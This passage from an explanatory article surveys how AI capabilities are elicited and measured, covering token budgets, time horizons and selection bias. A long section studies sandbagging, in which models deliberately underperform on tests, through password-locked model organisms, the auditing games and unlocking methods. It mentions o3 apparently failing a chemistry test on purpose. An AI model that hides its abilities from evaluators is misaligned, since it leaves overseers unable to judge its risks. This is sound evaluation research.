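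The evaluator uses development tasks to improve elicitation, then scores the model on separate test tasks. Without this separation, an evaluator who saw the model fail a test task could add a hint to the prompt that happens to solve it, and the score would partly measure the evaluator's knowledge. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the fixes were too specific. The evaluator may still fix spurious failures on the test tasks, because those fixes are supposed to be too general to hint at the solutions.

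Counting spurious failures as successes can overstate a model's ability. The model in the earlier example scored 72% after refusing a fifth of the questions. METR's most lenient option would raise that to 92%, above the 90% it achieved on the questions it attempted. Removing the refusals and running those tasks again therefore seems better. METR is deliberately lenient because it wrote the guidelines for safety testing, where missing a dangerous ability is worse than overstating one. It worries, among other things, that a developer might tune a model to fail the test while keeping the underlying ability.

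METR lists too little training in following instructions as one cause of spurious failures. By that standard, many of GPT-4 base's failures in the 2024 study may have been spurious, and an evaluator following METR's guidelines would have had to fix them before reporting a score. METR calls the guidelines informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

### How a search for the ceiling overshoots

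Trying many protocols creates a different problem if the evaluator tries them all on the test questions and reports the best result. Suppose that K prompts all have the same true success rate p, and the evaluator scores each on the same N questions. On average, the top score will exceed p by about

e(K) × √(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p)/N).

The last factor is the standard error of a single score. The correlation ρ is included because an easy set of questions raises every prompt's score together, which doesn't help to separate the prompts. e(K) is the average of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

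With p = 60%, N = 200 and ρ = 0.75, the best of fifty equally good prompts will seem to score about 63.9%, and the best of three about 61.5%. An evaluator who tried fifty prompts on a chat model and three on its base would therefore find a difference of 2.4 points even if the two models were equally able. The best score so far never falls as the search continues, so a graph of it against effort will rise even if the later prompts are no better than the earlier ones.

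Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this inflation in 11 open models on university-level maths and law questions, using two automatic methods of searching for prompts. On the questions used to choose it, the winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a rule that spread its choice across the whole shortlist, depending on the subject and the method. This difference overstates the effect of luck. The rule gave a prompt that scored five points higher only about 5% more weight, so some of the difference arose because the best prompt really was better. They also chose a prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging the results over ten splits. The winners' scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that average.

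The inflation can be much larger when there are few questions and the search is long. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a model repeatedly proposes changes and keeps those that score well. After 19 rounds, the systems' own estimates of their gains were too high by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest set of questions used for selection and 1.8 points with the largest.

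Public rankings of models have the same bias, because the top score is the best of many noisy results. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias for a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by repeatedly drawing random samples of the problems and re-ranking the 173 entries. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation in that score was 0.9 points. That is more than the median gain of 0.8 points across the 13 times the record rose in 2025. Among equally good entries, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

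In a dangerous-capability evaluation, overestimating a model's maximal performance is at least the more cautious error, and it may partly offset the underestimate that comes from missing better protocols. But an evaluator does not know the size of either error, and should not assume that they cancel.

### Time horizon

Percentages become hard to interpret when tasks range from a minute's work to a week's. METR therefore summarises an agent's performance by the length of task it can manage. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent has an even chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. If t is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success is

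P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other reliability p, in the form METR published in March 2026:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from contractors who were new to the problem, so someone already familiar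 with it would probably be quicker.

The estimates are very uncertain. METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. Its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Most such changes came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

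METR applies a version of its guidelines here. It chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, runs the agent six times on each test task, and then checks whether the token limit was high enough.

### What more tokens bring out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has studied the token limit more closely. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents far larger token budgets than such tests usually allow. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

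These late successes lengthen the time horizon considerably. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, gives 80% horizons on the hacking tasks at two token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the best models available, it rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Across models from the previous year, horizons grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

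The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest of these tasks would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the figure was an extrapolation beyond the tasks it had tested. In May, AISI had kept the 2.5 million limit so that it could compare models over time, and because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a horizon.

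McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, in the same simple scaffold. A model could summarise its earlier work when its context window was nearly full, and it could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the rest it received only confirmation that the program had saved the answer.

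| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

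The rows differ in how much the token budget increased. On TerminalBench it rose by less than half, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench it rose to more than 600 times the usual budget, but every model had levelled off before reaching the usual amount. The gains on the first two benchmarks also varied widely between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems.

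HealthBench scores levelled off as runs got longer, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate runs and took the best, the share of answers above a fixed standard rose from 50% to 78%. This is a pass@k gain, so it helps a patient only if someone can pick out the best answer. The main curves are similarly lenient because they credit a run with its best submission so far, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, so they cannot fall. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores, especially on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse.

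Extra effort can lower a score. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models attempt 100 programming problems each, for a total of 500 cases. The models solved 419 when they answered once. In a protocol that used more computation, each model wrote three programs and then judged which was best, and the total fell to 376. Much of the loss came from runs in which the judging step failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437, and choosing by the example tests printed with each problem raised it to 453. The candidate programs were the same throughout. In METR's terms, the missing choices were a spurious failure, and without the repair, more computation would have appeared to make models worse at programming.

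Newer models usually gain more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues divided the models' progress into solving more tasks, solving them more consistently, and solving them with fewer tokens. To exclude lucky successes, they counted a task as within reach only if a model solved it in at least two of five runs. Newer models reached more tasks on every benchmark analysed and were more consistent on all but HealthBench, while token savings were more uneven. A small budget therefore tends to understate a newer model's ability by more than an older one's and make progress look slower than it is. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

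None of these experiments compared a base model with its chat version. But if post-training teaches a model to use a long run, a low limit will hide more of the chat model's ability than of the base model's, and a small apparent tax could result from stopping too soon.

It is less clear whether one long run is better than several separate attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that once an agent has had to summarise its earlier work a few times, using more tokens to continue the run improves results no faster than using them on independent attempts. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models in McFadyen and colleagues' study did better in one run of 10 million tokens than in the best of ten runs of 1 million.

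### Summarising a curve

A single number cannot fully describe a score that depends on how much someone spends. In July 2026 METR set out the main ways to choose that number, treating an agent's score as a function s(x) of expenditure x, which can be money, tokens or time. An evaluator can report the score at a fixed expenditure, the score where the curve levels off, or the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score.

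Suppose a developer tests a model before and after some stage of training, and gets these invented scores:

| Spending per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| After | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 |

At $10 of spending, the training seems to have lowered the score by 10 points, but at $100 it seems to have raised it by 8. The earlier version levels off at 52, while the later one is still rising at $1,000, so its plateau is unknown but is at least 70. A score of 50 costs $10 before the training and about $32 after it, roughly three times as much, assuming the score rises linearly with the logarithm of spending. A score of 60 costs $100 after the training, and the earlier version did not reach it at any spending level tested.

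METR does not recommend one measure for every purpose. A company with a fixed budget for each task needs the score at that budget, while anyone worried about a determined attacker needs the score at the high-spending end of the curve. Tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score shows how quickly an ability becomes affordable. METR also describes comparisons with people, such as the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget.

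The cheapest way to measure the curve is to let an agent run to the largest budget and record its score along the way, as METR did in its GPT-4 study. But an agent that knows it has only $10 might plan differently from one with $1,000, and METR thinks agents should ideally know their budget. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that enforcing a token limit changed how many small programming repairs agents completed, but telling them the limit had no more effect than adding any other sentence. This suggests that the cheapest method is acceptable for short repairs, though planning presumably matters more in tasks that take days.

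### Longer tasks need more tokens anyway

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns that rising costs may only reflect longer tasks, which also take people more time. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens to complete a task that is ten times as long, it is doing more work at the same fraction of what a person would cost. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising that fraction, for example by spending eight times as much on the same problem.

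By this standard, some of the rise in AISI's curves hardly counts as hidden ability. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours for its simulated attack on a company network, and no model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens stops an agent partway through such a job, much as a 20-minute exam would stop a good essayist. The low score reflects that limit, and an attacker who can afford more tokens will not stop there. But it would be misleading to credit the higher scores at larger budgets to clever elicitation.

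AISI's own data bear on how much of the rise this explains. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, the tokens per hour of human work stay constant, and at 0.7, a task ten times as long needs only about five times the tokens. Either result would support Redwood's reading. Yet AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, which would be a much steeper rise unless those figures are very loose. If the steeper rise were right, agents would become more expensive relative to human labour as tasks got longer, and Redwood's distinction would explain less.

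The way the unsuccessful runs ended indicates more directly whether a larger budget would help. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, 39% of the unsolved runs on TerminalBench ran out of tokens, compared with about 14% on FrontierMath and only 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. A larger budget could let the TerminalBench agents finish their work, but the repetitive runs still had tokens left and would have needed a different prompt, a better scaffold or a fresh start.

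## Tests on models trained to hide an ability

An evaluator who raises the token limit or improves the prompt can see a score go up, but can't tell how much ability is still missing, because nobody knows the model's true maximum performance. Some researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do badly unless it receives a certain signal, and measure how well it does with the signal. Then they check how close an elicitation method can get to that score without the signal.

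The main worry behind this work is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of an ability it has. For example, OpenAI's o3 seems to have failed a chemistry test on purpose. Known natural cases are too rare to study systematically, so researchers build "model organisms", which are models they train to show an unwanted behaviour.

### The password lock

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The trained models did well on prompts with the password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and poorly on prompts without it.

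Greenblatt and colleagues don't count a success if the prompt supplies the capability itself, as a French dictionary would in a test of translating French words. The password doesn't help solve the problem, so a good score with it shows that the model has the ability.

Suppose a locked model scores s without the password and C with it, and reaches a score of a after someone applies an elicitation method. The share of the gap recovered is

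R = (a − s) / (C − s).

If the model scores 20 without the password, 80 with it, and 65 after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 75% of the gap and fallen 15 points short of the score with the password. The share recovered can exceed 100%, because more elicitation effort might raise the model above its score with the password.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and steering

Greenblatt and colleagues mostly tested fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on programming, maths, finding mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

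Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models surpassed it but often stayed far below their ceilings, no matter how many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this limitation weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

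Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, usually closed most of the gap on programming and code criticism, where the locked model sometimes answered correctly on its own. It did worse on maths when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were too few correct answers to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They tested models with ordinary password locks and models with a sturdier "circuit-broken" lock, in which extra training disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability for both locks, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the sturdier lock. They found that combining methods helped,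 and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, re-tested the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, using standard methods, and got a rather different ranking. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%.

| Accuracy (%) | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
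|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

On the ordinary password locks, prompting easily beat fine-tuning, the opposite of what the work of Greenblatt and colleagues would suggest. The number of demonstrations may explain this result. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues compared budgets as small as four and sixteen demonstrations. If they used similar budgets here, they fine-tuned on far fewer demonstrations than the few hundred needed for MMLU. The fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. The table is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, but it shows that an evaluator can fine-tune a model, see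 a low score, and miss an ability that five worked examples in the prompt would have brought out.

A recovery score always depends on both the method and the lock, so prompting may have succeeded partly because the locks were weak. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that their models were a poor test of prompting methods, since the team had made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts.

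### Setting one coordinate inside the model

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed in the earlier study because the researchers used the wrong kind of edit. After each layer of a model, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. Le and colleagues averaged this state over questions that a locked model answered honestly and over questions that it answered badly. The difference between the averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, and the product h·v measures how far the state lies along it. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount in such a direction. Reference-grafting instead sets the position to t*, its average value in honest answers:

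h → h − (h·v)v + t*v.

They applied this at five layers in each of eleven password-locked models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tested the models on school science questions. Grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in every model. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and adding noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. Grafting also recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked models, but only 44% on a third.

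Results from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, suggest why weaker edits fail. Its position along v was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved it from −28 towards +68, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply around 61% of the way, then levelled off. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, covers only 29% of the distance. Across the eleven models, that edit recovered from 6% to 101% of the gap, depending partly on where the honest value lay.

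With a lock of this kind, the score can stay flat because the effort hasn't yet reached the threshold. An evaluator could mistake this for a sign that the model is near its ceiling, which is how a flat score is normally interpreted.

Where the edit is made also matters. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), by the same three researchers, proposes that early layers record that the model should answer badly and a later layer uses this record to determine the answer, so a single edit should work only between those points. Such an edit recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models the researchers had locked by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%.

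The claim that grafting matches fine-tuning compares methods that used different information. Fine-tuning used correct answers without the password, while grafting needed no correct answers but relied on the password to find the honest value. Just two pairs of honest and dishonest examples were enough to recover 97% of the gap, but an evaluator who suspects a model of hiding an ability doesn't have the password. In one test on hazardous knowledge, a graft built from a few password-unlocked science answers recovered about 90% of the gap, while a version built without any password recovered only about 28%. A direction found in models that had only been told to answer badly recovered almost nothing in fine-tuned models.

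Grafting largely failed on circuit-broken models. On those that Le and colleagues built, it widened the gap by 11%, while fine-tuning closed no more than 19% of it. On one that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when only the model's choice of letter was scored. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery in coherent answers was 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how much usable ability a method restores. The ability did remain in Tan and colleagues' circuit-broken models, where they restored the full score by copying in the internal record that a password leaves.

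### Telling sandbaggers from decoys

A higher score after better elicitation doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, or holding back on purpose, because harmless models also improve. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. The game took place mainly at AISI, with researchers from Anthropic and the safety group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models. Cedar sandbagged on a wide range of tests and Oak only on hacking challenges, and both did better when given a password. The other three models were harmless, but Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

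A blue team had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagger a probability of at least 90%, or a harmless model a probability of at most 50%.

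| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, before training | Probability of sandbagging, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly before training and two afterwards. Its early success, with Oak, was partly accidental, because its strongest suspicion about Oak concerned a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. The team was also confident that Cedar was the only one of the five models a developer should deploy.

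The blue team mistakenly gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model. Although the team had the original Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference, it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and found ordinary failures suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed. An automated transcript reader made a similar mistake with Baobab when it flagged the model's score of almost exactly 50% as a possible attempt to look average.

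Prompting misled the team too. The team looked for prompts that raised scores by a surprising amount, but harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes with irrelevant prompts. The typical gain was larger in several harmless models than in Cedar.

Probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, did better. Deception probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to change its verdict.

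The most useful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct example of the test. This raised Cedar's scores above what its password could unlock. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak, or to train Yew at all. When the researchers tried it on Oak after the game, its score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 points, whereas its password raised it by only 13. The count of two out of five therefore somewhat understates what the method could have achieved.

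Harmless models also improved when given one example. Baobab improved by 10 points on expert-written science questions, and so did the trusted reference on a set of reasoning problems. Some of these gains were probably new learning. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could repeat the game in the example.

It also mattered which test the example came from. Training Cedar on one test usually raised its scores on the others, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, but training Oak on one test hardly raised its other scores. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This is usually enough for measuring an alignment tax, since the size of the loss doesn't depend on whether the model was holding back deliberately.

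### Planted and natural cases

Locking the eleven models that Le and colleagues studied lowered their accuracy by 77 to 98 percentage points, though nearly all the ability survived. A large fall in score after a short round of training is therefore poor evidence that an alignment tax includes a large loss of ability. But the losses in ordinary post-training may be harder to reverse than those caused by locking.

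A lock may be unusually easy to undo because researchers add it late in training and only briefly. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in tiny models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that had learned it through fine-tuning. That was still a small amount of data, but the result may not hold for full language models, which are far more complex.

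Greenblatt and colleagues also had to train their models to perform well when given the password, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to elicit. They therefore consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about intentional sandbagging. Most alignment-tax comparisons concern accidental failures.

Some locks are so fragile that success against them means little. In two of their four tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on a few of the *weak* model's answers slightly raised its accuracy, although those answers were no better than those it was already giving. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that audits based on fine-tuning may erase the planted behaviour and so only appear to succeed. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), narrow training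 can also degrade a model's general abilities and make its output less natural, so that it no longer resembles the models it is supposed to represent.

The training technique also affects the results of methods that look inside a model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 54 small models with seven training techniques and found that how easily researchers could interpret a planted behaviour depended strongly on the technique.

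A method that works on a few locks may fail on others, as happened with noise injection. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding noise to a model's weights was a reliable signal of sandbagging across models and datasets. Noise injection later recovered almost none of the hidden ability in Le and colleagues' eleven models. In the auditing game's models, the best noise level multiplied accuracy by an average of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, a difference too small to be much use.

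Testing more models doesn't solve this if they are all locked in the same way. Eleven successes on a random sample of all hidden abilities would put a method's failure rate below about 24% with 95% confidence. Le and colleagues' eleven models weren't a random sample, because the same researchers locked them all in the same way, so their results put no limit on how often grafting would fail elsewhere. The same caution applies to *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), which found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning could reliably elicit sandbagging models' hidden abilities even when the supervisor was weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* notes that the study's planted sandbagging may be more superficial than any a model learned by itself, and that the tasks were short.

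Real sandbagging might also be easier to catch than sandbagging that researchers train into a model. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that underperformed strategically, without being trained to, might have to reason about when and how to do it, and evaluators could look for that reasoning.

The best defence of these experiments is that they set a minimum standard for methods of finding hidden abilities. *Password-locked models*, a post by a Redwood Research author, proposed the idea as a "stress case" for evaluating models that "aren't trying". If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is present, its failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. On this reasoning, a developer shouldn't declare a model safe because many prompts failed to bring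 out a dangerous skill, since many prompts also failed to expose Cedar.

This defence is persuasive for safety testing but less so for alignment taxes. A method that fails on a model trained to hide an ability may still work on one that has only misunderstood the question. Eight worked examples recovered most of the score Llama 3 had lost in arithmetic, so they are worth using even though they can't unlock every password-locked model.

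## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Researchers who lock an ability behind a password know that the model has it, but nobody can be sure of that with an ordinary model. Fine-tuning worked best overall in *The Elicitation Game*, but with enough data it can also teach a model abilities it lacked. Suppose a chat model scores 55 on a chemistry test, and 80 after training on 10,000 chemistry questions. The extra 25 points could come from old knowledge, new knowledge or a mixture. Someone estimating an alignment tax who counts new learning as recovered ability will underestimate the tax. A safety evaluator who makes the same mistake will report a dangerous ability that the model learned during the evaluation.

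### Counting the bits that training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information a model takes from its training data. If the model already has an ability, a little information should be enough to bring it out.

Their measure comes from data compression. If a model gives an answer the probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 16 takes 4 bits and a near-certain one takes almost none. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and they both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. She then encodes the second answer with the updated model, and they repeat these steps for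 the rest of the list. This procedure is called prequential coding. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

Some of the bits Alice sent are no help with new questions. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would still need to encode the same number of fresh answers. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

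EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th answer just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss per answer on new questions.

If the answers are coin flips, each takes about 1 bit to send, and each new one still takes about 1 bit with the finished model. The EDL is therefore about zero, even if the model has memorised every training answer.

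A single example can also provide a lot of information. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely to be correct, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" then provides 10 bits of information and identifies the rule. Elicitation may work like this when one example is enough to show which of a model's existing skills the task requires. But Donoway and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a low-entropy label can provide that much information on average. The 10-bit "yes" would occur only once in 1,024 cases, and a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than 1 bit on average. Real training examples often contain whole worked solutions, which can provide much more information.

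Answer formats complicate the measurement. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", those words take some bits to encode in the first few examples and almost none later. Early training then looks informative even if the model has learned nothing about the subject, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself.

As the training set grows, EDL per example should follow a different curve depending on whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If the model already has the ability, the first few examples produce most of the improvement and EDL per example falls steadily. If it doesn't, the first examples may hardly help with new questions, and EDL per example can rise until the model learns to combine the parts of the skill. In the invented case below, two models start at 4 bits per answer.

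| Training examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability present: bits per new answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ability present: EDL | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ability present: EDL per example | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ability absent: bits per new answer | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ability absent: EDL | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Ability absent: EDL per example | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

For the model without the ability, encoding the first four answers in order takes 4, 4, 4 and 3.5 bits, or 15.5 in all. Once trained on those four examples, the model would need 3 bits for each of four new answers, or 12 in all. The difference, 3.5 bits, is its EDL. After eight examples the two models perform equally well, but the model that already had the ability needed 4 bits of usable information and the model without it needed 20. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would see no difference between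 them. With more data, the model without the ability would run out of things to learn and its EDL per example would fall too, so an evaluator has to begin with very small training sets to see the rise.

Donoway and colleagues report finding these patterns in several model families, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Their most convincing evidence comes from teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication in ordinary notation. A task that had shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the measured information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to tasks from reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning, finds that a single example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

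A small EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because new information can also be short. A stranger's birthday takes less than 9 bits to specify, but a model can't reliably output it until somebody supplies it. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons need to hold the method fixed. Donoway and colleagues have worked out EDL only for supervised fine-tuning.

### How small an update can be

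Another approach is to limit how many parameters training can change. If changing only a few produces a large improvement, the rest of the ability must already have been in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions of parameters, recovers 95% of it.

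Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. They raised the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems by training 13 numbers of 16 bits each. Those 208 bits hardly seem enough to hold a method for solving word problems. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to absorb all the detail in a written solution, much of it irrelevant to being right, whereas a reward indicates what matters. One theory they offer is that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

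The untrained model may have had even more of the ability than the headline result implies. Elsewhere in the same paper, under a different training and testing setup, it scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises this only to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have made up for an unsuitable prompt or answer format. Harder problems provide better evidence. Across six maths benchmarks, the model trained with 13 parameters averaged 50.1. Morris and colleagues compare this with 40.3 for the untrained model and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion parameters, both taken from earlier work by Zeng and colleagues. By these figures, training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them.

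Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, so fine-tuning could partly have brought out memorised solutions. That would still be elicitation, though of something less useful than a general skill at maths. Morris and colleagues tested only maths, and it would be risky to assume the same holds for other subjects, such as laboratory biology, where a model may lack the facts.

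### The claim that alignment is superficial

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through preference training, in 65%.

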